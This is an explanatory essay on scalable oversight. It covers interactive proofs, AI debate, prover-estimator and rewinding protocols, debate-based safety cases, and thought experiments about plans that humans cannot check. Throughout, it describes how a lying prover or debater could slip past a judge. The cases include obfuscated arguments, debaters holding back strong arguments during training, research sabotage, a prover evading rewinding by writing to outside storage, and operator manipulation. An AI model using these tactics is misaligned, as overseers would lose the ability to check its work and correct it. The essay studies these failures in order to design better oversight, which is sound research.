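In round 2, the judge asks for a formula for f(4, y). The true answer is (4 − 3y)(1 − y), whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 4. The prover needs values that add up to −7, so it sends −7 + 7y. The judge picks y = 2, where the prover's formula gives 7. The judge then computes f(4, 2) directly, gets (4 + 2 − 8)(1 − 2) = 2, and rejects the claim.

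Each lie forces the prover to tell another, until the judge can check one without help. The prover goes undetected only if the judge picks a number at which a false formula agrees with the true one. In round 1, both formulas are straight lines, which meet at a single number, 34 in this arithmetic. In round 2, the true formula includes a y² term, and two different formulas of that kind can agree at no more than two numbers, here 1 and 71. The prover's chance of success is therefore at most 3 in 101, whatever lies it tells.

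*SumCheck* (2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that the chance of accepting a false total is at most md/p, where m is the number of switches, d is the highest power of any switch in the formula, and p is how many numbers the judge can choose from. With 100 switches and 400 rules, d is at most 400. The judge would use a prime p larger than 2^100 so that the count cannot wrap around. The chance of error would then be below one in 10^25, and the judge would need 100 rounds instead of a search through 10^30 settings.

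A sufficiently powerful prover could also convince a judge that the count is zero, and therefore that an objective built from such rules is safe, even if its safety has no short certificate.

### From counting to IP = PSPACE

Adi Shamir extended the method to games of moves and countermoves. Addition can express that at least one of the planner's moves works, and multiplication can express that the plan works against every reply. But each multiplication can double the highest power in the formula, so after 100 of them the formula could be far too long to send. The protocol can use extra rounds to replace high powers with low ones. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, this doesn't change the formula's value when every variable is 0 or 1.

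The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a fast judge who questions a prover can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Interactive proofs work only for these problems, because a computer with that much memory could work out the best prover's replies itself.

How much the prover adds depends on unproved conjectures. If P were equal to PSPACE, which most theorists doubt, the judge could find all these answers quickly without a prover. The nearest thing to a proved gap concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table by adding up many products of its entries. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November 2026 that no fast method built only from arithmetic operations, such as addition and multiplication, computes the permanent. This theorem, VP ≠ VNP, does not rule out other kinds of fast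 methods. A fast judge can check a program's answer for the permanent by running the same program on other tables, as Arora and Barak explain. Passing this check shows that the answer is very likely right, but the program may still be wrong on another table.

The prover's work is a more practical limit. In the sum-check protocol, the number of terms an honest prover has to add up generally doubles with each extra switch. Shamir's prover can take exponentially longer than the computation it is proving. The MIT notes describe a later protocol, by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, for computations that can run in a fairly small number of stages of parallel work. Its prover's running time is bounded by a fixed power of the computation's size, and its judge does far less work than it would take to repeat the computation.

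### An opponent in place of algebra

All these protocols need an exact formula. The judge caught the false count by evaluating the formula with a switch set to 4, but a traffic engineer can't say how acceptable a plan would be with a switch set to 4. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE can fail when the computation relies on an oracle, such as human judgement, that answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. The paper keeps the judge's advantage by making two provers compete.

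*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems debate a question before a human judge. Each system states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both systems to win.

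In one example of a debate, Alice and Bob argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They never discuss beaches or the weather, because each reply attacks the other side's last point. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bali beat Alaska.

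To see how far this can reach, replace the human with a fast test H that accepts or rejects.

| Who speaks | What the judge can establish about question q | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H accepts q | P |
| One system | There is a statement x such that H accepts q with x | NP |
| Two systems, once each | There is an x such that, for every reply y, H accepts q with x and y | Two levels above P |
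| Two systems, for as many turns as the question needs | There is an x such that, for every y, there is a z, and so on | PSPACE |

The number of turns in the last row may grow as a fixed power of the question's length. In the game with 100 switches, for example, Alice says that the planner can force every rule to hold, and Bob says the opponent can prevent it. They play the game, with Alice as the planner, and the judge checks the final setting against the rules. The judge sees only one of the possible sequences of replies. If both sides play perfectly, whoever is right about the question wins.

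Soundness requires much less than perfect play. A lone liar can get past a sum-check judge only by luck. But Alice could lose a debate by making a bad move, even if she is right that the planner can win. The judge relies on the honest debater being good enough to beat the liar.

### Following a dispute down to one fact

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how a debate can settle a question that is too large for the judge. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. Whenever Bob disputes a range, she must split it in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to her previous claim, so at least one is false, and Bob disputes that half next.

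| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge adds up Alice's counts at each step and finally tests whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If she had said six and given the true count for each half, Bob could not have found a half with a false count. Doubling the range adds only one step, so a dispute about all numbers up to 2^100 would take about 100 steps.

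The same halving works for a simulation. If Alice and Bob disagree about how a traffic plan turns out after a million simulated steps, Alice states the condition of the roads halfway through and Bob says which half contains the error. After about 20 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. This works only if the simulator has no randomness, and it settles only what the simulator will do.

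These debates are short because one claim can summarise many facts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simpler debate in which each side can only reveal individual facts, and the judge updates perfectly on them. If each debater alone has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, optimal play leads to the truth. With fewer turns, the error can be large. For example, suppose the question is whether an even number of 11 switches are on, each set by a fair coin toss, and each side has ten turns. One debater can reveal ten of the switches while the other spends every turn on irrelevant facts. The judge is still left with a 50% chance of either answer, because it depends on the last switch.

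Debate can help with questions people care about only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and treat it as an empirical question whose answer depends on the setting. The rules of the prime-counting debate make it true by forcing a liar to leave a false count that an opponent with enough computing power can find.

### The handwritten-digit experiment

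In 2018 language models could not yet hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image hidden from the judge. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. After stating their digits, they took turns revealing one non-blank pixel each, up to a total of four or six. They could not lie about a pixel but could choose misleading ones.

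The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The winner was the debater whose claimed digit the judge rated as more likely. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |
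| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |

The two percentages in each row measure slightly different tasks. With random pixels the judge chose among ten digits, but in a debate it chose between two. On the other hand, the liar had nine attempts at each picture, one for each wrong digit, and won if any succeeded.

Much of the improvement came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. When the liar did not have to commit, and won if the judge picked any wrong digit, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Most of the successful lies were that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because the debaters could reveal only non-blank pixels. The honest debater therefore could not disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

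The debaters in this experiment knew more than the judge because they could see the picture. The researchers also told the honest side which answer was true. The experiment did not test whether a judge can follow debaters who reason better than it does.

### Debaters with limited computation

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. To refute a false count of the primes up to 2^400, Bob has to know which half of the range contains the error. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^200 steps, too many for any real system. A dishonest debater might exploit such limits with an obfuscated argument, whose error an honest opponent cannot feasibly find.

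Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore changed the requirements for a successful protocol. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to win without doing much more work than solving the problem directly would take, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge must do far less work than either side.

Their simplest protocol has Alice write out every step of her reasoning. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of human judgements stays the same regardless of T. One example is a contract drafted by a language model. Every passage matters, because misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Having a person read the whole document for each training example would be too expensive,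 but with this protocol they would read only the disputed passage.

The judge does not read the full argument, so the protocol also lets the parties question separate copies of each debater, a technique called cross-examination. The copies cannot communicate, so a dishonest debater who changes its story to suit each question risks contradicting one of its copies. Police use the same method when they question two suspects in separate rooms.

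Human judgement also varies from person to person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and she predicts that three-quarters of people would see such a flaw in one study. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

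Small errors in such predictions can add up, so the theorem depends on a number K that limits their effect on the final answer. If each judgement's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the final answer's probability shifts by at most K times that amount. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 judgements are all "yes". Lowering each one's probability of being "yes" from 100 to 99.99 per cent lowers the conclusion's probability by almost 10 percentage points, so K is about 1,000. The number of human judgements grows with K², and the theorem saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. The argument in this example would not meet that condition if it had only a few thousand steps.

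Even when K is 1, settling the disputed step takes about 20 million human judgements with the published protocol's constants. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used Lean to check a version of the theorem with different constants. The theorem guarantees that the number of judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, not that it is small enough to be practical.

### What the theorems require of a question

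An interactive proof requires a question precise enough that the judge can turn it into a formula and compute the formula's value at a chosen point. The judge can do this for "Does any setting obey these rules?" but not for "Which refrigerator best fits my values?", however capable the prover is.

Debate can use human judgement where no formula exists, but the dispute has to end in a question that the judge can answer correctly. The judge does not always need to understand the subject to do this. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow the dispute to one inference: if every object of a certain kind is unique, and this object is of that kind, then it is unique. The judge could confirm that step without knowing what the objects are.

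Doubly-efficient debate also requires that a person with enough time and patience could have verified the whole argument. The debaters must be able to write the argument out in steps and predict human judgements accurately. The theorems define the right answer by those judgements, so if people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, an honest debater has to reproduce their mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions.

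In the city's case, a claim that a plan cuts the average journey in a given simulator to under 20 minutes could meet these conditions, because the argument is a long series of steps that anyone can run. A claim that residents will still be glad of the plan in ten years meets them only if somebody can break it down into judgements that people make reliably. An AI system might also reach the right answer quickly through a computation that can't be written out briefly enough for people to check, however patient they are with each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such computations among the problems their theorems do not cover.

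## What the debate theorems assume, and newer protocols that assume less

The debate theorems assume that one debater argues for the truth and can find the flaw in a false argument, and that the judge's answers are correct. Researchers have tried to weaken each assumption, but most of the resulting protocols work only for arguments that still hold despite a few errors.

### When nobody can find the flaw

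In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people debated physics questions before human judges. They changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics, such as using cross-examination to deal with ambiguous claims. But they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can locate.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime, picks a number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and RSA-2048 itself. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which, and he loses if he objects to a true one. If he could always pick a false one, he could factor the number by repeatedly splitting the range.

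Bob can support his side by proving that the quick test is reliable. Alice can then reply that one of his steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because Bob might persuade the judge that errors in his proof would be much easier to find than factors of a huge number.

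Physics questions were harder. Barnes and Christiano describe a way to defend any answer. The debater picks a subclaim that is substantial enough to support the answer, and that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater argues for it, then repeats the process many times, and ends up either defending something true or with many false claims to build on. Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew up two, and each had about 30 claims with less than half the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a final step to side with the honest debater.

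Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and fails if any of them is false. Every step is true in an honest version, while an obfuscated version has one false step and nobody knows which it is. If Bob challenges a step at random, the judge finds it true in every honest debate and in 999 out of 1,000 obfuscated ones. The judge would need about 3,000 obfuscated debates to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the false step, which is three times the work of checking the whole argument.

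Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw in it. The argument must be either small enough to search or robust, meaning that it stays correct unless many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no such argument. For example, long experience can justify an expert's 90 per cent confidence even if the expert can't write out reasons that a layperson could check one by one.

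Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out all her steps, so an honest Bob can read them. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that even when the AI system's own computation is short, a version of that computation that people can check may be far too long to write.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieve Bob of having to find the flaw. In their protocol, whose first version appeared in 2025, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

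1. Alice states whether a claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach a question the judge can answer.

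Alice gains points when Bob's next estimates, or the judge's final answer, show that he was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points when they show the opposite. Bob's score is the negative of hers.

Alice splits the earlier 1,000-step obfuscated argument into ten subclaims, each of those into ten more, and each of those into ten steps. Bob says that the conclusion is false because exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. He gives each of the 100 subclaims at the next level a 99 per cent chance, and each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9 per cent chance.

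Suppose Alice says that 99.9 per cent is too low. If she can't tell which step is false, the judge will find her chosen step true 999 times in 1,000, and she gains 0.001 each time. The other time she loses 0.999, so her average gain is zero. Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is for this to work. Alice also gets a small reward if her opening answer agrees with Bob's estimate, so she would have done better to admit that the conclusion was false.

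The theorem has two parts. In both, d is the number of rounds of splitting, and ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims.

- **Completeness:** if Alice tells the truth, can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, her average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average score to at most p/ρ^(d+1) plus a small error, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs only moderately more computation than she does.

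For example, with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is always right averages at least 1/256. If she is right 90 per cent of the time, Bob can keep her to about 0.9/256. Training therefore rewards honesty, but the difference it has to detect is small.

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that 400 of 600 studies find effective. At least 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, four will be wrong on average. The chance that 100 or more are wrong is then at most 4 per cent, because otherwise the average would be higher than four. This holds even if the studies' errors are related, so ρ is 4.

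A chain of reasoning is much less stable. Suppose a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, and exactly one of them is always false. Each subclaim can then have a 90 per cent chance of being true, even though the conclusion is certainly false. Here ρ is 10, the number of subclaims. With three levels of splitting, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of 10^3 debates, which is no better than checking steps at random. If ρ were 4, it would take on the order of 4^3, or 64, debates.

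The protocol therefore rejects arguments that are too unstable, without separating Barnes and Christiano's long honest arguments from the obfuscated ones. This is safe, but the judge misses some correct answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

The theorem also calls for some caution because the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong. The error was in how it defined stability, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed it. The new proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but nobody can run the procedure that constructs Bob because it needs the correct answers at every step. Bob's computation also grows roughly as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split, so ten subclaims increase it by a factor of about a billion.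 It is an open question whether ordinary training would find a good enough Bob.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raises other open problems. Alice must estimate probabilities accurately to know which subclaim to pursue, and the institute asks whether she could win without doing so. It also asks whether a better protocol could restore counterarguments, which the 2018 debates allowed and this protocol drops.

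### Why human judgement rules out the usual proofs

In complexity theory, a theorem relativises if it remains true when everyone can consult the same oracle, whatever answers it gives. Here the oracle is human judgement.

The 2018 debate theorem relativises, meaning it still holds when the debaters and the judge can all query the same oracle, such as a person who answers questions. The debaters make their moves and the judge checks only the final position, so if that check includes asking a person something, the judge can ask. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, whatever the proof, because it is false for some oracles.

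Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed more recently that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle, a result Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*. The difficulty arises when the computation's output depends on every answer. Suppose 1,000 people each answer yes or no, and the output is whether the number of yeses is even. A prover can reverse the output by lying about one person's answer. A judge who asks 100 of the people will miss the lie 90 per cent of the time, because their answers don't help the judge check the other 900. In a debate, an honest opponent names the person the prover lied about, and the judge has to ask only that person.

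One way around this is to use an oracle with more structure. When the oracle is a database, whoever runs it can convert it into the kind of formula that the older proofs need, one that also accepts numbers other than 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues give a protocol that then checks a computation on the database with a single query. The protocol relies on cryptography, and nobody has a comparable formula for human judgement.

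Another way is to have the oracle sign its answers. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) considers an AI system that decides from an employee's medical records whether the employee can work at heights. A physician answers the medical questions and digitally signs each answer. The system can then prove to the employer that its conclusion follows from signed answers, without revealing the records. This doesn't require an honest opponent, but the employer has to trust the physician. The physician also has to answer every question that comes up in the computation, so the method makes checking easier without reducing the number of human judgements.

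### Checking without an honest debater

Even with a good protocol, two AI debaters might both leave a false claim unchallenged. Chen and colleagues worry most about debate's assumption that one debater is truthful, since it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

They replace this assumption with one about the computation. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. This allows a single untrusted prover to convince the judge:

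1. The prover fixes a list of the answers that it says the oracle gives.
2. It proves that the claimed result follows from that list. This step no longer involves the oracle, so the older algebraic methods work.
3. The judge picks some entries at random and asks the oracle whether they are right.

If the claimed result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers on the list must be false. Suppose ε is 5 per cent. Each random check then has at least a 5 per cent chance of finding a false answer, so the chance that 60 checks all miss is at most 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. With 90 checks it is about 1 per cent. These figures are the same whether the list has a thousand entries or a billion.

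The honest prover in these protocols can consult the oracle as often as it likes. If the oracle is a group of people, consulting it that often would take as much work as the judge is trying to avoid, so a real system would have to predict most of their answers. The published protocols reject the result after a single mismatch. A prover that tries to be honest and predicts each answer with 99 per cent accuracy would pass 60 checks only about 55 per cent of the time. A practical version would need to tolerate some mismatches.

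### Rewinding the prover

The list may be too long to send. If the judge instead asks for entries one at a time, a lying prover could wait to see which ones the judge checks against the oracle, answer those truthfully, and keep its false answers for the rest of the proof. The judge therefore has to make sure the prover settled on the whole list beforehand.

Deployed proof systems usually do this with cryptography. That relies on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard.

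*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on the prover being an AI model that runs on a computer the judge controls. The judge saves the model's state just after it has settled on its list, asks for one entry, then restores the saved state before asking for the next. The model has no memory of earlier questions, so it can't adjust later answers to fit, and its replies behave as if they came from a list written down in advance. The prover also encodes the list so that any two valid versions differ in many places, which lets the judge verify the calculation by reading only a small part of the encoded list.

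The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the prover can store information somewhere the judge doesn't rewind. For example, a model that can write to an outside file or message another system could keep a record of the earlier questions.

Guan and colleagues tested what resources this protocol requires, using images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small network, built like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment, that guesses a digit from six pixels. Each computation ran the network on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether most of its guesses matched a proposed digit.

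| | Smallest computation | Largest computation |
|---|---|---|
| Views of the image | 256 | 67,108,864 (2^26) |
| Median oracle queries by the judge | 76 | 80 |
| Judge's time compared with running the computation | 6,976 times as long | 0.12 times as long |
| Prover's time compared with running the computation | 4,809 times as long | About 59 times as long |

The judge made a median of about 76 queries across all sizes, because the robustness hardly changed. Reversing a typical result would have required changing about 30 per cent of the network's answers. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. At about seven million views, judging began to take less time than running the computation. This comparison understates the possible savings, because the researchers had computed the network's answers in advance and looked them up in a table. The number of queries would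 matter far more if the oracle were people or a large model.

The test was easy. Guan and colleagues used the first 50 images that were sufficiently robust and for which the network's majority vote was right. They also point out that a judge could estimate a simple majority without a prover by asking about the same number of random questions. The protocol becomes useful when the computation combines the answers in a more complicated way or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the experiment tested neither case.

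### When the verdict depends on one fact

It is reasonable to assume robustness for an average or a majority vote, but not for many safety questions. A single clause can make a contract ruinous, and a single backdoor can make a program unsafe. If all but one of 10,000 judgements about a program are "safe", whether the program is safe depends on the remaining one.

| Share of the prover's answers that must be false | Chance that 60 random checks miss them all |
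|---|---|
| 30 per cent | About 1 in 2 billion |
| 5 per cent | 4.6 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4 per cent |

To have a 95 per cent chance of checking the one bad judgement among 10,000, the judge would have to check 9,500 of them. An honest and capable opponent could point to the bad one immediately.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing a question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well when a decision depends on a few questions with noisy answers, but it does not help with the backdoor. If five people examine each of the 10,000 parts, there are 50,000 answers, and a prover can hide the backdoor by changing only three, or 0.006 per cent, which is a smaller share than before.

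I think this is the most important limit on using the newer protocols to detect exploits. The parked car in the traffic simulation was easy to notice because it stayed in view for the whole run. Detecting one harmful step in a plan with thousands of good ones would require either an opponent who can find that step or a proof that covers every step.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can reduce random errors by asking many people and taking the majority answer. If each person is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 25 people will be wrong on fewer than one in 1,000 questions. But if all 25 share the same misconception, their majority is no more reliable than one person. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors of this kind.

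Training can make the problem worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise AI research for human approval, the mistakes that remain are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper also points out that existing protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. If ten tests each miss a danger 10 per cent of the time and fail independently, all ten will miss it once in 10 billion cases, but if they have the same blind spot, all ten could miss it once in ten.

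Geoffrey Irving's 2025 essay *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to guard against a limited number of such errors. Suppose people answer at most 1 per cent of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, Bob chooses up to 1 per cent of all questions. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her argument would still hold if the human answers to any 1 per cent of questions were wrong.

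Bob can't write out such a set, so the protocol saves a copy of him and asks the copy whether a given question is in the set. The judge resets the copy after each question, as in the rewinding protocol, and samples questions to check that the set contains no more than Bob's allowed share of them. But the copy would have to work out in advance which answers to reject, and Irving does not know how a debater with limited computing power could do that.

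It also matters which questions the 1 per cent refers to. People might be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally face, but trained debaters could steer almost every argument to the other 1 per cent. Developers can measure which questions the debates reach, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

One commenter asked how to measure the error rate when there is no answer key. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers for comparison. He also suggested raising the assumed error rate until the system stopped making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. He acknowledged that this would choose the rate based on what was competitive rather than what was safe.

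The same commenter raised a more basic problem. If Bob chooses his set after hearing the topic, he may be able to include every question relevant to that topic. Questions about one city's traffic make up far less than 1 per cent of what people are asked, so Bob could reject every human answer about the plan, and even a correct argument would lose. A smaller allowance would give Bob less power but would also protect against fewer human errors.

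### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would look like for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. Developers would have to defend four claims:

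1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, and Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate, which was then unpublished. The claim also needs reliable human answers, so they limit the agent to research questions that involve no value judgements, where they expect people to have fewer systematic biases.

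The first claim faces a problem that the debate theorems don't address. A debater might avoid trying certain strong arguments so that training never rewards it for using them. If both debaters avoided objections they didn't want people to know about, their debates would look thorough, but the judge would never hear those objections. One suggested test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further against her. If her score hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to obtain a reliable guarantee, and they expect to need new methods for examining the inside of a model.

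The fourth claim depends on where developers use the agent. In the sketch, one copy only answers questions, while another runs experiments in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff reset the datacentre after each run of about 12 hours. Developers aim to limit the damage from any single decision and to retrain the agent before bad decisions can add up. If a bad decision could waste at most $1,000 and developers retrained the agent every 100 decisions, the company would risk at most $100,000 between retrainings.

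Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument from this sketch. Even a complete version would limit only how often the agent was wrong, and the damage from each error would depend on the setting. A city could accept one bad plan in 1,000 for timing its traffic lights, which it can change back the next day, but not for demolishing bridges.

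## Thought experiments about exploits that cannot be recognised

Every protocol so far depends on the judge eventually answering some question correctly. A debate can narrow a thousand-page argument to one line, but that doesn't help if the judge reads the line, hears the objection and still gets it wrong. Anyone who saw the car parked on the ramp could tell what was wrong, but several writers have described exploits that a judge might miss even when shown the whole plan.

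### Plans that depend on unknown facts

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as broadly capable as people, to kill everyone. Three items on the list concern checking:

- A system that is better than people in some domain considers options that they don't, so they can't foresee everything it might do.
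- Its outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they can't tell from an output whether the consequences will be good.
- A powerful plan that people couldn't have made themselves will use facts they don't know, so they can't work out all of its results from what they do know.

In one of his scenarios, seeing everything an AI system sends might help a reviewer very little. The system emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the products in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory for building more machines. The reviewer could read the full sequences beforehand without learning what the proteins would do together.

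The third item concerns what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, one powerful enough to stop anybody else from building an AI system that destroys the world. His stand-in is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he doesn't recommend it. He holds that human checking can't make any plan this powerful safe to use. He adds that nobody could be sure of seeing through a plan by an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them.

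People can often check facts they could not have discovered. If an AI system published the factors of RSA-2048, anyone could confirm them by multiplying. A system whose plan relied on unknown chemistry could state the new fact and propose an experiment to test it. But Yudkowsky wants the judge to foresee all the results of a plan, and an experiment confirms only the results it measures. A trial can show that a drug lowers blood pressure without showing what it does to patients after 20 years.

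*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight alignment researchers at the AI company DeepMind on each argument. They largely agreed that a powerful system would have options people couldn't foresee. On the claim that the real world is too opaque for people to judge the consequences of a system's outputs, one agreed strongly, and another mostly agreed but thought people might be able to evaluate the system's reasoning instead. The claim about uncheckable plans was among the most controversial. One researcher rejected it because verification is easier than generation, and another because they disagreed with the idea of a pivotal act, a single decisive action that removes the danger. If many modest steps, such as better regulation, can reduce the danger, each may be simple enough to check.

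Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, and he expects that people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries about the first attempt where failure would be fatal, because nobody could learn from that failure.

### The air conditioner design

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. A chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but the novice still knows that the program won't reach out and knock the board over. He calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it also knows facts we don't and can use them to form strategies that we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful.

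His example is an eleventh-century family that wants to cool its home. They would understand a proposal to run river water over nearby surfaces. If someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running the machine or explaining it, they would have no reason to think it would work. An air conditioner heats a gas by compressing it, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then cools the gas by letting it expand. Someone who didn't know how pressure affects temperature could study every part of the design and still not predict that it would produce cold air.

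*AGI Ruin* applies the same example to human minds. People understand their own brains poorly, and those brains are subject to optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis. Yudkowsky therefore expects that a superhuman system could manipulate its operators with a strategy that would make no sense to them even if they saw it.

An exploit requires the judge to approve something harmful, but the eleventh-century judge makes the opposite mistake of failing to recognise a good design. A cautious judge who rejected the sketch would only miss out on a cooler house, and running the machine would show within minutes whether it works.

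Real air conditioners came closer to this. From the 1930s, many used chlorofluorocarbons, gases that seemed ideal because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. A buyer in 1950 could have run the machine, read the drawings and heard a correct explanation of how it cooled the room. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The harm depended on atmospheric chemistry that nobody, including the designers, had worked out when the machines went on sale. A system that knew about the harm could have offered the same machine without mentioning it.

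### The fusion power generator

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as advertised, so he puts the plans online and the world gets cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. The model does not deceive him, and would have answered yes if he had asked. Now anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home, and nobody can withdraw the plans.

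Wentworth expects this to become common, because the main reason to build powerful AI is to work on problems too complicated for people, where users are least likely to know what to ask. He compares such a system to a table saw that relies on its users being careful, which will eventually injure somebody, unlike a saw that stops when it touches skin. If each user has a 1 per cent chance of forgetting a vital question, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 300 users will forget it.

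One commenter replied that accidents have probably become rarer over the past few centuries as people have learned how they happen. That is a reasonable hope for technologies whose early accidents leave people able to learn. Another objected that the scenario is about misuse of a dangerous technology, not misaligned AI. A human inventor could make the same mistake, but the judge still approved a design that met the request and produced an outcome he didn't want.

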